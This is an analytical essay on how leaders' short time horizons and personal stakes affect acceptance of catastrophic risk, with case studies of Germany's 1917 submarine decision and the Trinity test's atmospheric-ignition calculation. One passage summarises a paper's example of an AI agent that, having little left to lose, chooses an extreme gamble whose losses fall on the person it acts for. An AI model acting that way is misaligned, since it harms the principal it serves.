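# How leaders' time horizons shape their willingness to accept irreversible catastrophic risks

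## What a time horizon is, and what makes a choice irreversible

A time horizon is how far into the future a decision-maker cares about consequences. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why governments, companies and voters give less weight to a loss in twenty years than to the same loss tomorrow. Time horizons matter a great deal for catastrophic risks, which are chances of harm on the scale of a society or larger, up to human extinction. The people who decide whether to take such risks mostly hold their posts for a few years and live for a few more decades, but the harm could continue indefinitely after they die.

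Suppose a leader with three years left in office can approve a project, such as a weapon, a war or a new technology, that will bring the country a large gain this year. The project also carries a small chance of a disaster that nobody could undo, which would probably happen after the leader has left office. The country gets the gain and bears the risk for as long as it exists, while the leader gets credit for three years. The leader might therefore approve a project that the country, on reflection, would reject. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from having only three years left, because the same leader may also be old, impatient, in a race with a neighbour, or in line for a larger share of the gain than of the loss.

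### Four kinds of short horizon

One cause of a short time horizon is having little tenure, or time in office, left. A minister with a year left may be forty-five, healthy and careful with her own pension, yet give little thought to what happens after she leaves, because someone else will take the credit or the blame. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, describes a commercial version called "underwriter hazard", in which the people who sell insurance gain by selling more policies now and leave the later consequences to their successors. Tenure can end on a known date, as it does for a last-term leader, whom the law bars from standing again. A leader can also face removal risk, a chance each year of losing office.

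Having few years left to live is different from expecting to lose office soon. An eighty-five-year-old monarch is very secure in office but will probably not live to see how a thirty-year project turns out. Age shortens the monarch's time horizon only to the extent that the monarch does not care what happens after their death.

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker gives later consequences less weight. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that put the average adult's rate at about 33% a year, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. A harm twenty years away keeps 38% of its weight at a 5% rate, but only about a third of one percent at 33%. According to the meta-analysis, such estimates are very uncertain and depend heavily on the setting, so the average is not a reliable measure of a particular president's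 patience.

The last kind is a deadline. A rival may be about to build the same thing, an election may be due in the spring, or the investors' money may run out. A leader facing such a deadline can care deeply about the next century and still have to choose within days. To outsiders, that leader looks the same as an impatient one who has no deadline.

Writers on risk often don't distinguish between the causes of short time horizons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* quotes the claim that organisations and the people in them "invariably" work to time frames poorly suited to rare disasters with very large consequences. That may be true, but the claim is too broad to help in choosing a remedy. For example, a longer term of office addresses short tenure but not the pressure from a rival who will finish first.

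### The odds a leader accepts

Before adding any time at all, it helps to see how far a leader and a society can come apart on a single gamble. Suppose an act brings a benefit B if it goes well, and with probability p it goes badly and brings a loss L instead. The expected gain is (1 − p)B and the expected loss is pL. Society does better by accepting whenever the gain is the larger, which rearranges to

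p/(1 − p) < B/L.

The left side is the odds of disaster. Now let the leader receive a share a of the benefit (money, prestige, votes) and bear a share b of the loss. The leader accepts whenever

p/(1 − p) < (a/b)(B/L).

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, society should accept a risk of at most 1%. A leader who gets 10% of the benefit and bears 0.5% of the loss has an a/b of 20, and accepts a risk of up to about 17%. This leader still cares about disaster, because they stand to lose about five times as much as they could gain, and so they want odds of roughly five to one in favour. Those odds would be very good for a private bet, but they are far too low for the country, which needs 99 to one.

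The other 99.5% of the loss, the externalised downside, falls on other people. The distortion comes from the gap between a and b, not from this externalisation alone. An ordinary citizen would also bear only a tiny fraction of a national disaster, but if they would get an equal fraction of the national benefit, the two fractions cancel and the citizen wants what society should want.

In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli call this ratio "political bias" and build a theory of war on it. In their model, fighting costs each of two countries a fraction of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction of the loser's. If the chance of winning is proportional to wealth, a leader with a bias of exactly 1 never wants to fight, because the expected gains and losses from this transfer cancel, leaving only the cost of fighting. If two countries are equally rich, a war would cost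 each a tenth of its wealth, and the winner would take a fifth of the loser's, a leader wants war only with a bias above 2.

Time plays no part in that result, which would hold even if the biased leader expected to rule for fifty years. So when a leader with a short tenure takes a terrible gamble, the short tenure may have had little to do with it, and one has to look at who stood to gain. Jackson and Morelli also point out that bias can drop below 1. A democratic leader who would lose office after a lost war has reason to overweight the losses from war, and is then more cautious than the country would want. The exception is a leader who expects to lose office after any result short of victory, and who may take a risk that is bad on average because only luck would save the position. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, and Germany in 1917 is a standard case. In the model,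 a country can also gain by deliberately choosing a biased leader, because a neighbour will pay more to keep such a leader from attacking.

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. Creditors, customers or the public bear any further losses, so the owners' share b shrinks as L grows.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a cap in which an AI agent acts for a person. The agent has 10 points and one round left, and must stop if it reaches zero. A moderate action gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. An extreme action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But the agent can lose only the 10 points it has, so its own average gain is 8 from the moderate action and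 9 from the extreme one. It picks the extreme action, and if that fails, the person may have to bear the rest of the 100-point loss. The paper also shows that having more rounds to come pushes the agent towards safe choices, because it has a future to protect. This is one way a short tenure can lead to recklessness, since an agent in its last round has no such future.

### Adding the years

If the disaster is twenty years away and the leader faces a 10% risk of removal each year, the leader has about a 12% chance of still being in office when it happens. A discount rate of 3% a year cuts the harm to 55% of its weight. If the leader cares about the disaster only if it happens while they are in office, both reductions apply, and the harm keeps (0.9/1.03)²⁰, or about 7%, of its weight.

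Society also discounts at 3% but cannot lose office, so its figure stays at 55%. The leader therefore behaves as if a/b were about 8, even when the leader's shares of the gain and the loss are equal. If the benefit comes now and the loss is still 99 times as large as the benefit, society accepts a risk of up to 1.8%, while the leader accepts up to 13%.

The acceptable risk of 13% assumes that harm counts "only if it happens while the leader is in office". If the leader instead cares half as much about the years after leaving as about the years before, the distant harm keeps 31% of its weight rather than 7%, and the acceptable risk falls to about 3%. Anyone who blames a catastrophe on short tenure therefore has to show that the leader didn't care what happened after leaving office, which is a question about motives that no constitution can settle.

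### Waiting in order to learn

An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifice once its results are known. In practice, choices vary in how reversible they are. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking whether a choice's effects would fade by themselves if people stopped sustaining them, and whether people could reverse the effects if they tried. A tax cut is fairly reversible by both tests, while the extinction of a species is irreversible by both, at least for now.

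Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed why irreversible choices call for extra caution, even from someone who does not mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument in its simplest form. An owner can develop or preserve a piece of land now, and faces the choice again in a second period if the land is still undeveloped. Land developed now stays developed, so only preserving it lets the owner choose in the second period, after learning which use is worth more. If X and Y are the later values of the two uses, the expected later value of preserving now is E[max(X, Y)]. An owner who fixes the later use today can expect only the larger of the two average values, max(E[X], E[Y]), which is never greater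 than E[max(X, Y)]. The difference is the option value, the gain from waiting when waiting brings information that could change the choice.

In this example, a leader can act now or wait one term to find out whether the act is safe. Acting now brings 10 this term, then next term another 10 with probability 0.8 or −60 with probability 0.2. The expected total is 10 + 8 − 12 = 6. Waiting, and then acting only if it is safe, brings nothing this term and an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 next term, so society should wait.

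A leader who is sure to leave after this term compares 10 from acting with 0 from waiting, and acts. If the chance of staying is s and the leader counts only results that come while in office, acting is worth 10 − 4s and waiting is worth 8s. The leader acts whenever s is below five-sixths, so a leader with an 80% chance of re-election would still act.

The leader may not be solely to blame, since an official with no stake in the next election could also recommend acting at once. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the project with no project, finds 6 against 0, and approves it, leaving out the chance to learn. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes this as how most such studies would proceed. Society's own choice also depends on small differences in the discount rate. With four-year terms, a society that discounts at 3% a year waits,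 and one that discounts at 5% acts. The leader and society differ regardless of the discount rate only when the disaster is large enough. If the loss is −6,000 instead of −60, society will wait at any reasonable rate, while the departing leader still compares 10 with 0.

Waiting has option value only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and there is a prospect of learning more. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the release of genetically modified organisms to illustrate a case in which only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and shows that the argument for waiting can then disappear. This gives people who want to go ahead a serious argument, since they can often say with some justice that nobody will understand the technology until somebody builds it. Anyone who disagrees has to point to a cheaper and more reversible way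 of learning, which does not always exist.

Delay can also do permanent harm. In the OECD chapter's example, climate policy, acting early spends money that can't be recovered, while waiting allows irreversible warming. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that one should commit only when the loss from waiting would exceed the expected value of what one would learn. A real deadline increases the loss from waiting and can make haste correct for society as well as for the leader. Inventing or exaggerating a deadline strengthens the leader's argument for haste without changing the actual loss from waiting.

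People seem to grasp the irreversibility effect in the laboratory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that subjects who expected more information later took less irreversible positions, as Henry had predicted. In the field, the effect may be modest. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting ordinary valuations right, such as the forest's worth to the rest of the world. According to the chapter, there are too few studies to know whether that holds generally. If it does, a leader's honest estimate of p and L will usually matter more than the leader's willingness to wait.

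A conflict of interest between a leader and the public does not necessarily lead to faster decisions. *The irreversibility effect and agency conflicts* (2013) finds, in one model, that irreversibility affects the decision in more circumstances when the parties' interests conflict than when they agree. The model builds on a theory of regulation in which one side hides information from the other, so the result is not specifically about leaders who are about to leave office.

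### Where a short horizon makes leaders cautious, and what lengthens it

The conclusion in the example depends on the leader getting the gain before the harm arrives. Suppose instead that the act brings a loss of 10 this term and a gain of 30 next term, with some chance of disaster after that. The departing leader counts only the loss of 10 and declines, whatever the odds. Many dangerous undertakings follow this second pattern, since armies and weapons programmes require years of spending before anyone benefits. A short horizon should therefore make leaders reckless when gains come early and harms come late, but timid when losses come early and gains come late. A case in which a short-tenured leader accepted large early losses for a distant and risky prize counts against the explanation.

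A longer horizon is not always better. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (2026), a study of charitable foundations, argues that an institution with no closing date may invest more in its own abilities, but that a fixed closing date can protect its mission from a later wish to survive for its own sake. Similarly, a ruler who expects to be in charge for decades might put staying in power ahead of other goals, because they have more to protect.

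People also care about what happens to their children, parties and reputations after they are gone. Psychologists call the wish to leave something lasting behind a legacy motive. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* divides this motive into a wish to have a real effect on future generations and a wish to be remembered well by them. A leader who wants to do good for future generations has a reason to decline a bad gamble, but one who wants their admiration may take it in the hope of winning.

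Some experiments suggest that a prompt can strengthen the legacy motive. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) asked some participants in an online experiment to write a short essay on how they would want future generations to remember them. Writing the essay increased donations to an environmental charity, intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways, and belief in climate change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Lasting Legacy Prompts Environmental Action* reports that, even without a prompt, participants with stronger legacy motives pledged more of a $10 bonus to an environmental group. The British Psychological Society's *Could reminding the rich of their legacy encourage charitable giving?* describes an experiment in which 23% of people who had thought about their legacy pledged money to a charity, against 15% of those who had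 not, though people may not pay what they pledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* summarises work by Wade-Benzoni and her colleagues, who reported a similar effect from reminders of death. This finding is more doubtful, because later experiments failed to reproduce the effect of death reminders on other attitudes, such as patriotism.

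These experiments involved private citizens and small sums. Giving up part of a $10 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a triumph in one's last year as president. Still, the experiments suggest that the weight people give to the time after them can change, and in the twenty-year example a moderate change in that weight lowered the acceptable risk from 13% to 3%.

Extinction is a special case because it kills the leader too and leaves no successor to inherit the damage, as one might inherit a debt or a ruined army. Growiec and Prettner show that a purely selfish person treats the risk of extinction as an addition to the risk of their own death. If the yearly chance of one's own death is m and the yearly chance of extinction is M, a benefit t years away has the weight (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, which gives a discount rate of about m + M. Removal risk entered the earlier calculation in the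 same way. With m at 2% and M at 1%, the selfish person discounts at about 3% and makes no distinction between dying alone and dying with everybody else.

In a family where children replace those who die, the 2% risk of ordinary death drops out of the sum and only the 1% risk of extinction remains, because descendants live on after an ordinary death but not after extinction. Growiec and Prettner derive the paradox in their title from this, that the more extinction risk people acknowledge, the less they value the future and the less they will pay to protect it. This holds for small reductions in the risk, but a measure that would eliminate the risk is worth more the greater the risk was.

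So a leader who gambles with extinction is risking the rest of their own life, which is why some calculations of how much AI risk people alive today would accept depend on how many years those people have left. A selfish leader of seventy might count only their own remaining fifteen years as the loss, leaving out everyone who would have lived afterwards. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so someone who holds it would not consider it a mistake to leave out those later people. They would still object that the leader ignored the roughly eight billion other people alive today.

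## Germany in 1917: leaders who expected punishment for any defeat

On 9 January 1917 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, met his generals, his admirals and his chancellor at Pless castle in Silesia. They agreed that from 1 February German submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. They knew this would probably bring the United States into the war against them. It did, and less than two years later the German Empire had collapsed. Political scientists often describe German leaders' conduct in this war as "gambling for resurrection", which means taking a bad bet because only luck can save you.

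### The decision at Pless

By the end of 1916 neither side could break through on the Western Front, and the British blockade had left German cities short of food. Germany still had alternatives to an unrestricted submarine campaign, including a negotiated peace. On 12 December the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered talks without naming terms, and a few days later the American president, Woodrow Wilson, asked both sides to state their terms. The Allies rejected the German offer, and Germany's reply to Wilson gave no terms either.

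Germany could also have stayed on the defensive in the west and continued its submarine campaign under the existing rules, which required a submarine to stop a merchant ship and let the crew get to safety before sinking it. Germany had kept to these rules since May 1916, after Wilson threatened to break off relations over an attack on a Channel ferry, the *Sussex*. Even so, its submarines were sinking more than 300,000 tons of shipping a month by the end of that year.

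In a memorandum of 22 December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, forecast that unrestricted submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away many of the neutral ships that supplied Britain. He expected Britain to lose about two-fifths of its shipping traffic within five months and to have to ask for peace before the 1917 harvest. He accepted that war with the United States was serious, but expected to win before American troops could make a difference. Bethmann Hollweg had resisted the plan for months, but at Pless he gave way, saying that he could not contradict the military if they thought the campaign essential.

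The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April. The submarines sank an average of a little over 600,000 tons a month from February to June, roughly what the navy had promised, but Britain did not collapse. The Royal Navy began escorting merchant ships in convoys, the British government took tighter control of food, and many neutral ships kept sailing. By November 1918 about two million American soldiers were in France. Revolution broke out in Germany, Wilhelm fled to the Netherlands, and a new government accepted the armistice.

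Germany could have called off its submarines at any time in 1917, but that would not have reversed American entry into the war. Waiting also had option value, because by the spring German leaders would have known much more about whether they needed to take the risk. The Russian tsar fell in March, two months after the meeting at Pless, and Britain was running short of dollars to pay for American supplies. The navy argued that a later start would miss the harvest, so the case for haste depended on the same forecast as the case for the campaign.

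### Why a leader who is losing may fight on

The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke set out the logic in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). In their model, the people who can remove a leader want to fight only worthwhile wars, but the leader knows more than they do about the chances of winning. They see how a war ends, but they can't tell whether the leader had good reasons for fighting it, because luck also affects the outcome. They therefore keep or remove the leader based on the result.

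Under this rule, the threat of removal discourages leaders from starting foolish wars, but it also gives them a reason to continue a war that is going badly. A leader who settles for a loss is removed from office, while one who fights on might still win. The public can't easily solve this by promising to forgive leaders who settle, because that promise would make them less afraid to start foolish wars.

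Suppose a settlement would do the country 10 units of harm and the leader would certainly lose office. If he fights on, there is a 20% chance of a victory that does the country no harm and keeps him in power, and an 80% chance of ruin, which does 100 units of harm. Fighting on does the country 80 units of harm on average, so the country should settle.

The leader compares his own costs. Let removal after a settlement cost him R, and let ruin, which also removes him, cost him D in total. Settling costs him R for certain and fighting on costs him 0.8D on average, so he fights on whenever D is less than 1.25R. Ruin has to be at least a quarter worse for him than removal before he will settle. More generally, if q is the chance of victory, he fights on whenever

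q > 1 − R/D.

If ruin is no worse for the leader than removal, any chance of victory makes the gamble worthwhile for him. If ruin is twice as bad as removal, the chance must be above 50%. For the country, ruin is ten times as bad as a settlement, so the chance would have to be above 90%.

This restates the acceptance formula from the previous section, with avoiding removal as the leader's gain. The formula has no discount rate, so a leader who cares as much about the next thirty years as about tomorrow would still fight on if he expected to spend those years in exile whether the war ended in a settlement or in ruin.

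### Regimes that punish a small defeat as harshly as a large one

The same calculation seems to apply to democracies. A prime minister who expects to lose office after any lost war has little more to lose from a larger defeat, and so should gamble too. The political scientist Hein Goemans examined this problem in *War and Punishment* (2000), which asks why governments kept fighting the First World War for four years. According to his summary in *Which Way Out?* (2008), the chance of losing office could not explain why they continued, but what leaders expected to happen to them after losing office could explain it for Germany and Russia.

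Goemans argued that a leader's willingness to accept a small defeat depends on the type of regime. A dictator who represses all opposition can usually survive a small defeat, and has good reason to accept one before it turns into a disaster. A democratic leader will probably lose office after a small defeat but can then retire in safety. The dangerous regimes are those in between, which exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully repress it. Their leaders expect exile, prison or death after even a small defeat, so they have no personal reason to limit the damage. Goemans also argued that such leaders may raise their demands as the war gets worse, because only large gains would compensate the people who had suffered.

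Germany in 1917 was a regime of this kind. Men over 25 elected the national parliament, but it could not dismiss the chancellor, who answered to the emperor. In Prussia, by far the largest state, votes counted for more if the voter paid more tax. The Social Democrats and the trade unions had millions of supporters and little share in government.

The severity of the punishment matters because most leaders care at least a little about their country. Suppose the chance of victory is still 20% and each leader feels 1% of the country's loss, which adds 0.1 to the leader's own loss from a settlement and 1 to the loss from ruin. Suppose also that a leader loses 1 from peaceful removal and 10 from exile, prison or death.

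| Leader | Personal cost of a small defeat | Personal cost of ruin | Total cost of settling | Expected cost of fighting on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 8.8 | Settles |
| Democrat | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | Settles |
| Leader of a regime in between | 10 | 10 | 10.1 | 8.8 | Fights on |

The democrat and the leader in the last row both lose as much personally from a small defeat as from ruin. The democrat still settles because a slight concern for the country outweighs losing office peacefully. The other leader has the same concern, but it is too weak to outweigh the prospect of prison. On this account, a country can make its leaders more willing to accept a loss by making life after office safer for them, even if it removes them just as often.

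### Do insecure leaders start more conflicts?

If leaders gamble when they are about to lose office, insecure leaders should start more international crises than secure ones. Chiozza and Goemans tested this in *Peace through Insecurity*, using 7,776 observations, one per leader per year, of 1,364 leaders who held power between 1919 and 1992. A simple comparison would have been misleading because starting a crisis can itself change a leader's chance of staying in office. So they first predicted each leader's risk of removal from other facts, such as regime type, economic growth, the leader's age and how long leaders of that country usually last. They then used the predicted risk to explain who started a crisis.

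They found the opposite of what the gambling theory predicts. In every type of regime, leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk. The chance of starting one in a given year was 2.8% against 0.9% for democratic leaders, and 2.4% against 0.8% for autocrats.

This is more surprising because, in the same data, victory greatly helped democratic leaders stay in office and defeat did them no visible harm, which should tempt a leader in trouble to gamble on war. Their estimated chance of losing office in a year was about 17% at peace, 9% after a victory and 15% after a defeat. Chiozza and Goemans cite an earlier explanation that leaders in trouble held back because leaders prefer to start wars when they have enough support to survive losing one.

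The method rests on some strong assumptions. One is that a leader's age influences the decision to start a crisis only through the risk of losing office. This is doubtful, since other researchers have linked age directly to conflict. Another is that the results of conflicts do not directly affect whether a leader starts one. When the two researchers dropped this assumption, the estimated effect of insecurity fell by half but remained statistically significant.

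Foreign rivals may also deny insecure leaders the chance to gamble on war. A government has a reason not to provoke a neighbour whose leader it suspects would welcome one. Using the same method, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets* that insecure leaders were less often the targets of crises. But their explanation also requires that a foreign threat help a leader at home, and they found that the risk of becoming a target had no discernible effect on a leader's chance of losing office.

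*Which Way Out?* argues that the evidence had been mixed because researchers had lumped together very different ways of losing office. Goemans collected data on 2,130 leaders from 1919 to 2003 and separated regular exits, such as retirement or losing an election, from irregular ones, such as coups and revolts. Within a year of leaving office, 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. In the irregular group, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died violently.

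Defeat in a crisis or a war raised the risk of an irregular exit but did not change the risk of a regular one. Leaders who started conflicts had a lower risk of both, especially of irregular exits. Goemans suggests that starting a conflict lets a leader send potential plotters to the front. His main example is Idi Amin of Uganda, whose war with Tanzania began in 1978 when he sent troops across the border to pursue mutineers from his own army. Goemans concludes that the argument for starting a war to stay in power holds only for leaders who fear removal by force.

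That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what he tested. He measured how conflict affects leaders, but not whether leaders who feared a coup started more conflicts. A gamble for resurrection also requires that winning protect the leader. Victory in a crisis did lower the risk of irregular removal, though the statistical evidence was weak, and victory in a war had no significant effect.

Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, apply the same idea to bargaining before a war. In their model, leaders concede more to keep the peace if the outcome of the dispute has less effect on their tenure, and if losing office has milder consequences. Leaders who expect a quiet retirement can therefore offer terms that would be too dangerous for leaders who expect prison.

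None of these tests settles the German case. The data begin in 1919, and the finding that insecure leaders are more peaceful is about starting a crisis. Chiozza and Goemans treat the decision to keep fighting as a different one. A leader who is already losing a war has much less to protect than a leader at peace who is considering starting one. Still, the finding is strong evidence against the broad claim that leaders become reckless whenever they might soon lose office.

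### Secret support for a riskier candidate

Better evidence on individual choices comes from German party politics in 2021. That April, the two allied centre-right parties, the CDU and the CSU, had to choose a joint candidate for chancellor. The CDU's leadership backed its own chairman, Armin Laschet. Seventy CDU members of parliament signed a confidential letter opposing this, which in effect supported the CSU's chairman, Markus Söder. A newspaper obtained the letter but never published the names. Langtry, Potrafke and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling for Re-election*, got the names from the newspaper and could compare the signatories with the CDU's other members of parliament. The signatories had expected secrecy, so they had little reason to sign merely to impress voters.

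The researchers regarded Söder as the riskier choice. He was polling well, but he had a reputation for changing his positions, and choosing him meant revolting against the party's own chairman shortly before an election. In their model, each member cares about winning the seat, not the margin. Suppose a member is 4 points behind. A safe candidate could shift her result by up to 3 points either way and a risky one by up to 8, with every shift in the range equally likely. She is certain to lose with the safe candidate but has a 25% chance of winning with the risky one. A colleague who is 4 points ahead is certain to win with the safe candidate but has only a 75% chance with the risky one.

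Langtry and colleagues studied 195 members, using forecasts of each constituency race from a few days before the letter. A member whose chance of re-election was 10 percentage points lower was 2.9 percentage points more likely to sign. The pattern appeared only among members who were standing again, as we would expect if members signed because they wanted to keep their seats.

Söder's popularity might also explain the result. A more popular leader might help a member in a close race a lot but does little for one with a safe seat, so threatened members could have preferred him without wanting risk. The result held when the researchers controlled for voters' preferences between the two men, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study supports the idea that politicians take more risk when they are close to losing office, but it doesn't show whether they would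 do the same if the risk were the ruin of their country.

### How well the German decision fits

Wilhelm fits the theory best. He held his throne for life, and losing the war was the most likely way for him to lose it. German conservatives feared that even a compromise peace would lead to revolution, or at least to democratic reforms that would end their power. If he believed this, a modest settlement would have done little to protect him, and he had reason to prefer a plan that might still bring victory. His exile after Germany's total defeat shows that the danger was real, but it doesn't show what would have happened to him after a compromise in 1917.

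The others at Pless are harder to fit into the theory, which treats "the leader" as one person, because the people in the room faced quite different consequences. Bethmann Hollweg had the most doubts about the submarines, but the greatest threat to his position came from the generals, who wanted the campaign and forced him out in July 1917, before the war ended. His risk of removal gave him a reason to agree to the campaign, but the generals were not waiting to judge its result. Paul von Hindenburg, the army's commander, kept his post after the defeat, and voters elected him president in 1925. His deputy, Erich Ludendorff, fled abroad for a time.

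Historians have other explanations. Gerhard Ritter, in his history of German militarism, stressed the military's power over the civilian government. By late 1916 Hindenburg and Ludendorff had great public prestige, and the Centre Party, whose votes Bethmann Hollweg needed in parliament, had declared that he should follow the high command's judgement on submarines. Even a chancellor who did not fear defeat might have given way to this pressure.

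A mistaken forecast is an even simpler explanation. Avner Offer showed in *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989) that the navy, in its calculations about food, badly underestimated Britain's ability to adapt. If the people at Pless believed that Britain would give up within five months, the campaign looked like a good bet for Germany as well as for them. In that case they were not gambling for resurrection, which requires a leader to take a bet he has reason to think is bad for the country. Many of those at Pless also thought that war with the United States would change little, because American factories and banks were already supplying the Allies.

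Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, disputed the figures in the navy's forecast before the decision. It is plausible that leaders who feared any compromise were too ready to believe the one forecast of victory, but this is hard to test because desperate leaders and honestly mistaken ones would both have accepted the memorandum. The best evidence would be private statements from early 1917 in which someone who doubted the forecast supported the campaign anyway because a compromise peace would bring down the monarchy. Bethmann Hollweg comes closest, since he called the campaign Germany's "last card" and still agreed to it, but he gave the military's judgement as his reason.

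The theory is therefore more convincing about why Germany's rulers would not settle for a modest loss throughout the war, which was Goemans's original question, than about why they chose unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. Short tenure in the ordinary sense explains that decision even less well. Nobody at Pless was nearing the end of a fixed term, and the plan's gains and dangers both lay within a year or two. If the Kaiser gambled for his throne, he did so because he expected to lose it after any defeat, and a longer or more secure reign in peacetime would have given him more to lose.

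## The 1945 atomic test: a risk to everyone, judged by a few

On 16 July 1945 the United States Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, some of the physicists working on the bomb had asked whether such an explosion could start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated, correctly, that it could not. If they had been wrong, the test would have killed everyone, a far greater loss than the one empire that German leaders had risked in 1917. Almost nobody outside the project knew the question had been raised.

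### Why the air does not burn

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was interested in a second kind of bomb, which would use the heat from splitting heavy atoms to make light ones fuse. He pointed out that nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, can fuse too.

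In the reaction that worried them most, two nitrogen nuclei combine to form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) gives the energy released as up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times what a molecule gives off in an ordinary fire. If the new nuclei heated the surrounding nitrogen enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread.

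Nitrogen nuclei carry a strong positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. Very hot air also cools quickly, because its fast nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the largely transparent air. If the air loses energy this way faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out. Bethe (1946) explained to the public why the sun can keep burning when the air can't. The sun is so large that radiation takes a very long time to escape, while a bomb heats only a small volume, which loses its heat almost at once.

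Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe made a first estimate and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). By Bethe's account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him.

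### The calculation and its margin

The fullest version of the calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so the wartime reasoning was probably similar, but LA-602 does not prove what the scientists had worked out by July 1945.

Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version they treated every collision between two nuclei as a fusion, even at speeds where the nuclei would normally repel each other. They then divided the rate at which hot air loses energy by the rate at which fusion would supply it. If this ratio, which they called the "safety factor", was above 1, the reaction would die out.

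The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the lowest value in the report as about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, which is a thin margin when life on Earth is at stake. But 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, and Bethe put the air around an actual bomb at about one million. To ignite the atmosphere, the bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. That would have taken some 1,500 tons of fissile material burned with perfect efficiency, and the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

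Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still recorded doubts. They wrote that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself in the atmosphere, though they thought this a distant possibility. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic contamination worldwide. They ended by calling for more work, because their argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it.

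The experiments came in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that made it possible to measure nitrogen fusion. The physicist Alexander Zucker and his colleagues, who had not been told why the government wanted the data, found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the most pessimistic assumption in LA-602 implied. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, concluded that no explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, and if a bomb of 20 million megatons ignited them.

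Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 left out one reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests had roughly doubled the share of that carbon in the air by the 1960s. The reaction could not have ignited the atmosphere, but its omission shows that three very capable physicists could list the dangerous reactions in air and miss one that later changed the atmosphere measurably.

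### Three in a million

In a 1959 article based on a conversation with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Some later accounts, including a note Horgan added to his interview, change the figure to one in three million.

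Bethe rejected the number when another physicist revived it in 1975. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which makes it doubtful how much of the interview took place. LA-602 compares two rates and gives no probability, so it is hard to see what calculation could have produced "slightly less" than three in a million.

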